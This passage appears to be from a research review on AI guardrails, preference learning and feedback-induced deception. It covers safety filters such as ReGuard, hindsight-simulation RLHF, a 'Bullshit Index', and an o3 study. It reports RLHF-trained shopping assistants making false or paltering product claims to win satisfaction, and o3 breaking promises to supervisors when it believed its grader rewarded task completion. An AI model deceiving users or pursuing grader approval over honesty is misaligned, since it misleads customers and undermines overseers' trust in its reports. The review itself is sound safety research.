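ReGuard learns these scores by trial and error in a simulator, using the discounted safety equation from Fisac's robotics work. The safety margin is based on outcomes, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget, so nobody has to label text as safe or unsafe. Training for the driving task took 66 hours on one graphics card. When ReGuard writes whole sentences, it blends its scores with those of the original Llama model, because training on safety alone tends to produce gibberish.

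Unlike the 2024 proposal, ReGuard searches during training for the AI's best action but not for the person's most damaging response. Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee of safety.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the AI chose every half second whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The team first let each system drive by itself:

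| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrail that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small Llama model trained on an AI judge's verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The comparison with GPT-5 is uneven because ReGuard was trained extensively on this track, where the obstacles never moved, while GPT-5 had no training on the task and little room to reason. Newer models have also since replaced all the general-purpose models in the comparison. The model trained on an AI judge's verdicts is a better comparison because it started from the same small Llama model as ReGuard. Their training algorithms differed, but the gap between 44.4% and 77.3% is good evidence that learning from outcomes helped.

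ReGuard is worse at monitoring than at driving. Its monitor passed 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could recover, but caught only 56% of those from which it could not. Approving an action that leads to failure is more dangerous than rejecting a recoverable one. GPT-5 caught 92% of the unrecoverable actions, but it rejected nearly everything, including 98% of the recoverable ones.

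A possible remedy is to simulate the outcome of each proposed action before allowing it, as some of Fisac's robot filters do. In Oh, Nguyen and colleagues' tests with a simulated robot car, a filter that did this had no safety violations, while one that relied on a network's safety values had some violations. ReGuard would need an accurate simulator during use to do the same.

The team then used ReGuard to supervise three Llama models of increasing size, without retraining it for each one. It raised the success rate of all three and beat the other guardrails. A monitor modelled on Llama Guard had a lower failure rate, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger, which isn't possible with a real moving car. Giving this monitor a recovery policy barely helped, because it had learned to recognise crashes one step ahead, when it was often too late to steer away. The team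 trained ReGuard's monitor and fallback policy together, so the monitor could step in while the fallback policy still had time to act.

In the shopping test, an agent could remove up to five items from a cart before checkout and had to bring the total under $50. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, and the original small Llama model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much. The task is also simple enough for a few lines of ordinary code, since removing the five most expensive items always gives the lowest total.

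The third test was the most similar to the example of the chatbot and the child. ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by a larger Llama model, and stepped in when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. The driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. A second version of the driver followed advice only if it sounded urgent, and otherwise did something else. Its failure rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%.

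But Pandya and colleagues put the correct steering action in ReGuard's prompt and told it that the second driver would respond only to urgency. The test therefore measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, and provided little evidence of whether it could work out the right advice. ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put its recommendation in capital letters. That may be what a driver needs just before a crash, but learning whatever wording makes people comply is also close to the manipulation that Bajcsy and Fisac warned about.

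Pandya and colleagues acknowledge two wider limitations. ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably detects when harm has occurred, which is much harder to build for a conversation about someone's health or savings than for a car on a track. Each version also learns one fixed definition of failure, so it must be retrained to adapt to a new user's allergy or budget rule.

### Other filters that use latent states

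Bajcsy's group, the CMU Intent Lab, has developed latent-space filters for robots without Fisac's involvement. In 2025, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy published a method that computes safety values in a robot's learned model of the world, so that a filter can handle failures other than collisions. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy then accounted for the model's uncertainty, to keep robots out of situations unlike their training data. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy studied how well such filters handle hazards that a robot can only partly observe, where the failures a filter infers may differ from the true ones.

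Some of this work aims to avoid relying on a fixed definition of failure. AnySafe, by Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, adapts a robot's filter during use, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) presents a single filter that takes its constraints from written instructions. A similar method could let a language-model guardrail adapt to a new user's needs without retraining.

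According to *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026), Karnik and Bansal (2025) applied latent reachability to language models to detect misaligned output early and steer the model away from it. Pandya and colleagues group this method with others that judge a single piece of generated text, whereas ReGuard learns from what happens over many actions. *BarrierSteer* (2026) treats the model's internal activations as the state of a dynamical system and uses learned safety constraints to steer them after each token. These methods suit harm that is visible in the text itself, but they would probably classify the advice about the bowl as safe.

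### Guardrails that predict consequences

By 2026, several other groups were building guardrails that predict the consequences of an agent's actions. Their advantage over ordinary guardrails can be small. *SafePred* (2026), which protects agents that operate computers, labelled individual steps as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy, compared with 89.5% for the best guardrail that did not predict consequences.

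In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), Zhao, Liu and colleagues tested this kind of guardrail with four newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. A language model predicted the consequences of each proposed action, and the guardrail blocked those predicted to cause harm. In digital office tasks, all four agents followed safety rules more closely. GPT-5.6-Terra's rule-following score rose from 72.5 to 78.3 out of 100, but its task-completion score fell from 89.8 to 85.2. On average, the agents used about six times as many tokens. In simulated household tasks, only one of the four completed more tasks safely.

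Predictions about the more distant future were also less reliable. Some of the safety gains persisted when Zhao and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so the agents may have been reacting to the presence of a warning more than to its content. These results count against the hope that safety will improve automatically as models become more capable. They apply less directly to ReGuard, which was trained on outcomes, because Zhao and colleagues used general language models as predictors without that training.

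Other projects share ReGuard's aim of doing more than refusing. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) trains a monitor on whole conversations with a simulated user. The monitor can ask about the user's intentions or redirect the conversation before it resorts to refusal, which makes it closer than ReGuard to the dialogues that Bajcsy and Fisac had in mind. *LEANGUARD* (2026) can repair a blocked action by trying up to 32 edited versions and returning the first one it can prove follows the rules. In its tests, agents that recovered after a block solved about three-quarters of their tasks, while those that did not recover solved about 35%. Part of that difference may be because agents recovered more often on easier tasks.

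Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, come closer to the kind of guarantee Fisac seeks. Their filter represents an agent's situation as a short list of true-or-false conditions, such as whether the agent can write to a protected folder. The filter uses logs of past actions to bound the probability that the agent will ever cause irreversible harm during a task. The bound holds for any AI model behind the filter. In tests with seven controllers, six built on open models, the filter allowed no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes.

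Their equation also averages over possible outcomes, but averages the probability of failure instead of the safety margin. In the bill-payment example, it would give the true risk, 5%, so the filter could reject the payment if the user's limit were 1%.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. Suppose an action has two outcomes, one of them harmful, and 1,000 logged attempts never caused harm. If the filter tracks 100 combinations of situation and action and must be right with 95% confidence, Baheri and Wei's formula still allows a 6.4% chance of harm on each attempt. Lowering that to 1% takes about 41,000 logged attempts without harm. The guarantee also depends on engineers choosing the right facts and listing every possible outcome of each action. It assumes, too, that the agent can always stop safely and hand over to a person, an assumption that holds for an agent managing files but not for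 one steering a car at speed.

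## How AI learns what people want and how feedback misleads it

A guardrail can stop an AI agent from causing harm, but the agent also has to find out what its user wants. People rarely state their goals in full, so the agent has to infer them from people's behavior, ask about them, or learn them from people's ratings of its work. Fisac has studied all three methods, and his work on the third shows how training on ratings can lead a language model to mislead its users.

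### A person who teaches and a robot that expects it

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats learning what a person wants as a game between that person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on a goal θ that only the person knows, so the robot has to infer θ from the person's actions. The person has a reason to make those actions informative, because the robot is more useful when it infers the goal correctly.

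In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) solved this game by modelling the person's choices with exp(β Q), the formula Fisac also used to predict pedestrians. But here Q measures how well the team will do given the robot's current beliefs, so an action can score highly because it corrects a wrong belief. This makes the person "pedagogic". The robot is "pragmatic" because it updates its belief about θ assuming that the person chooses actions this way.

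In one example, a person wants to make soup, which needs puréed tomatoes, toasted bread and no spinach. The robot thinks she wants salad, which needs chopped spinach, chopped tomatoes and toasted bread. On her second turn, she waits instead of adding spinach. A robot that takes her actions literally assumes she is behaving as if it already knew the recipe. It learns little from her waiting, since she may be leaving the spinach to the robot. A pragmatic robot expects that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach to make this clear, so it infers that she wants soup.

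Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that a person wants salad rather than soup, and someone who wants soup would wait 90% of the time. If the robot thinks someone who wants salad would wait 60% of the time, seeing her wait raises the probability of soup only from 20% to 27%. If it thinks someone who wants salad would wait just 10% of the time, the probability rises to 69%.

With four possible recipes and β = 5, the pragmatic robot and pedagogic person made the right meal 97% of the time. The standard method, in which the person ignores what the robot is inferring, succeeded 46% of the time. At β = 1, where the person's choices are much more random, the rates fell to 29% and 24%.

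These figures come from calculations in which the simulated person behaved exactly as the robot assumed. A real person may not be trying to teach the robot. If she waits because her phone rang, the pragmatic robot will interpret the pause as a signal and may start making soup. To teach the robot, she also needs a rough idea of what it believes, and the two have to share a convention. Fisac and colleagues point out that a person can press a blue button to request a red object, but only if she and the robot both expect the button to mean that.

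A robot can also ask people what they want. In *Introspective Planning*, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024) had a language model list possible actions, look up explained examples of similar tasks and then score each action. The robot keeps every action that scores above a threshold. If more than one is left, it asks the user which one they meant. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, uses 400 earlier tasks to set the threshold so that the intended action stays on the list at a chosen rate, here 85%. On household tasks that included safety hazards, the robot asked unnecessary questions in 6.4% of unambiguous cases, compared with 51.3% for an earlier method, KnowNo. When it acted without asking, it was wrong 21.6% of the time, versus 35.3% for KnowNo. When the model chose directly, without the statistical guarantee, these error rates fell to zero and 3.8%.

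### Ratings that depend on a forecast

Language models learn much of what people want from ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), evaluators compare a model's outputs, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. But the value of advice often depends on what happens after the user acts on it. An evaluator who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict that outcome, and what the AI said can make the prediction too optimistic.

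*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Fisac co-wrote, proposed a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. It appeared in the Findings of the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. After the AI gives advice, a simulated user acts on it and a model of the world predicts the result. The evaluator sees this result before giving a rating.

The foresight value of an interaction is the benefit the evaluator expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The hindsight value is the benefit expected under the world model, which does not need the conversation as input.

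Suppose a shopper needs an 8K television, and a cheap one with no listed resolution has a 30% chance of being 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1, and no purchase 0, so buying this television is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, the shopper should buy nothing. If it claims that the television is 8K and the shopper becomes 95% sure of this, the foresight value of buying, which is based on what the shopper expects, rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. An immediate rating therefore rewards the false claim. The hindsight value, which is based on what the shopper actually gets, is still −0.4 on average, so honesty scores better in hindsight, at 0.

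The simulator can be wrong without changing this. If it puts the chance of 8K at 45%, buying is worth −0.1, and honesty still scores higher. The chatbot can't raise that estimate of 45% by lying, because the simulator's prediction doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper. Liang and colleagues conclude that the AI has no incentive to distort the simulated outcomes.

That is true of the outcomes, but the chatbot still influences whether the shopper buys. If the simulator estimated the chance of 8K at 80%, buying would appear to be worth 0.6, and training would reward any claim, true or false, that led to a sale. A simulator's errors don't necessarily reward deception, but a large error in a product's favour can.

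Hindsight feedback also has to cover enough later steps. Liang and colleagues prove that the value an evaluator misses by stopping after N steps shrinks exponentially as N grows. If each step is worth between 0 and 1, and each counts 90% as much as the one before, everything after step 50 can change the difference in value between two AI policies by less than 0.05.

### Testing hindsight on shoppers

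The team trained small Llama models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see each product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Each customer required one feature and usually wanted the cheapest product that had it. "True utility" was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77.

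The training feedback came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played the customer and the evaluator, and also simulated the outcomes. When one assistant was trained on immediate ratings, its average satisfaction score reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. When it was trained on hindsight ratings, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. True utility was still 0.12 when the assistant's own, much smaller model simulated the outcomes, which is good evidence that the method can tolerate some error in the simulation.

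The team then tested two trained assistants on 200 people. Each person shopped in one scenario with one assistant, rated it, learned whether any product they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the team used these choices to calculate the regret rate.

| | RLHF | RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
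| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The most important result is that the assistants received nearly equal immediate ratings. People could not tell from the conversation which assistant was misleading them, so collecting more immediate ratings would not have exposed the problem.

The study is weaker evidence about how human ratings would shape a model, because a language model stood in for people during training. The team checked this stand-in on ten scenarios, each judged by 30 people. The stand-in agreed with the majority's preference between two shops every time, and its actions matched people's with 95% accuracy. But ten scenarios is a small sample, and all involved the same kind of shopping.

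Hindsight feedback misses some failures when the evaluator learns only about the product the customer bought. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant had information on one for $770 but mentioned only another for $950. The customer got adjustable racks and had no way of knowing about the cheaper machine. Showing the evaluator the facts about every product would expose this failure, but in real life people rarely learn about the options they didn't choose.

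### Measuring indifference to truth

In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced without regard for whether it is true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. Liang, Hu and colleagues, again including Fisac, applied this idea to language models in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), using the assistants from the RLHS work.

They measured four forms. Empty rhetoric is fluent language with no substance. Paltering misleads with statements that are literally true, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risks. Weasel words are vague qualifiers, as in "studies suggest our product may help". Unverified claims are confident assertions without evidence.

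They also defined a Bullshit Index, which compares what a model asserts with what it appears to believe:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that each statement is true (from 0 to 1) and its claim (1 for "true", 0 for "false"). An index near 0 means claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means they are almost unrelated.

Suppose a model's beliefs in four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it claims that the first two are true and the last two are false, r is 0.99 and the index is about 0.01. If it claims that the third is true as well, r falls to 0.65 and the index rises to about 0.35. If it lied about all four, r would be −0.99 and the index would again be about 0.01. This fits Frankfurt's distinction, since a consistent liar is not indifferent to the truth.

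But exaggeration can also look like indifference on the index. The claims that scored 0.35 could come from a model that says "true" whenever its belief is above 0.15. Such a model's claims consistently follow its beliefs, but its threshold for making a positive claim is very low.

For the main test, the team created 3,600 shopping scenarios and varied what the assistant knew about the cheapest product. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that this product had the feature the customer needed:

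| What the assistant knew | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The listing didn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The older Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. Its index rose by 0.285, and the team's estimates of the model's beliefs suggest that they were still largely accurate but that its statements reflected them less closely.

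Paltering also became more harmful. The team estimated how much each form of bullshit reduced the customer's true utility when the other three stayed the same. The loss from paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89. A loss of 0.89 is almost as large as the difference between buying nothing and buying an unsuitable product. In one example, a customer needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Before RLHF, the assistant named the two that had one. Afterward, it promoted a cheaper machine with no filter type listed, said it "may meet your requirement", and added that a corded vacuum never runs out of battery.

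### How much the measurements can bear

The assistants were small models, already outdated in 2025, and their training rewarded little except a customer's satisfaction. Developers of commercial models also train for accuracy and can penalise flattery directly. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports that Meta's change in post-training between Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B cut sycophantic agreement about tenfold. The internal components involved in sycophancy and in lying overlapped about as much as before, so the newer training may have suppressed the behaviour without removing what produces it. Still, the drop shows that training on feedback doesn't have to make models steadily more sycophantic.

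Liang and colleagues also tested larger commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a broader benchmark with 100 assistant roles. All four forms of the behaviour became more common when the prompt told the model to serve both the user and a company with conflicting interests. Asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering. These tests show that larger models behave this way too. But because the tests changed only the prompt, they can't show that RLHF caused the behaviour.

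The counts of the four forms of bullshit are less reliable than the counts of false product claims. Human raters barely agreed on what counted as bullshit. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's α, ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The AI judge that did the counting matched the majority of raters in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of them agreed. But matching the majority means little if another ten raters might have voted differently. For false product claims, the judge only had to work out whether the assistant said a product had a certain feature, because the team already knew whether it did.

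The measure of belief is also rough. The team asked the model whether a product had the feature and used the probability of the first token of its answer. The question allowed only yes or no, even when the listing gave no information. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) handles a related problem more carefully by asking the model again in a fresh context, without the instructions that may have encouraged a false answer. It also adds up the probabilities of different ways to say true or false. If a model gives "True" and "true" 30% each and "False" 10%, the probability of "True" alone would suggest a belief of 0.3, while the combined measure gives 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86.

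The index scores on the broader benchmark deserve particular caution. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, which would mean almost total indifference to truth, but the test included only scenarios in which the product had a flaw. A perfectly honest model would disclose the flaw every time, and the index is undefined when a model's claims don't vary. The scores also don't match the correlations listed with them, −0.48 and −0.13, which would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87.

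### Whether a model can be indifferent

Some philosophers object to applying the word "bullshit" to AI. Pritchard (2026), in *AI and Bullshit*, argues that a language model can't, strictly speaking, bullshit, because a bullshitter has motives that matter more to them than truth, and a model has no motives or beliefs. He still considers models untrustworthy, as bullshitters are, because a model that is usually right could just as easily have said something false. Similarly, an alarm clock that works 99% of the time but sometimes fails for no apparent reason can't be relied on before an important interview.

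Liang and colleagues infer a model's "effective" beliefs and intentions from how it represents facts and which outcomes it favours, which lets them avoid claims about its inner life. Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, judges the outputs themselves instead and concludes that some but not all are bullshit. *The Polite Liar* (2025) goes further, arguing that RLHF meets Frankfurt's definition of bullshit by design because it rewards satisfaction and gives truth no weight.

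The RLHS results count against that last claim. Both assistants learned from an evaluator's satisfaction, but one became more truthful because its evaluator knew how the purchase had turned out. Truth can affect a rating whenever the rater can discover it. The dispute over beliefs matters for the index, which needs something to compare claims with, but it doesn't change whether a customer who buys the wrong television was misled.

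### Models that learn to please their grader

A study of a far more capable model, OpenAI's o3, suggests that the problem extends beyond customer satisfaction. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training, then trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

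Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The model had therefore become more sensitive during training to what it believed about the grader. Before reading any documents, the late version broke the promise at a rate close to 87%.

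In both the o3 run and *Machine Bullshit*, training that rewarded a judge's approval produced a model that would be dishonest to get it. The o3 run doesn't replicate *Machine Bullshit*, because it didn't train on customers' satisfaction and the test measured broken promises instead of false claims about products. Its result still makes it harder to dismiss the shopping experiments as a quirk of small models, although it doesn't show how much safety training would have helped.

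Hindsight feedback makes a rating a better measure of whether the advice helped, because the rater has seen the outcome. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues the grader's approval can behave exactly like an honest one while the grader rewards honesty. An assistant trained with RLHS might therefore tell the truth only where it expects someone to check the result. Their method could test this by teaching one copy of the assistant that evaluators see outcomes and another that they rate conversations right after they end, and comparing how often each copy lies.
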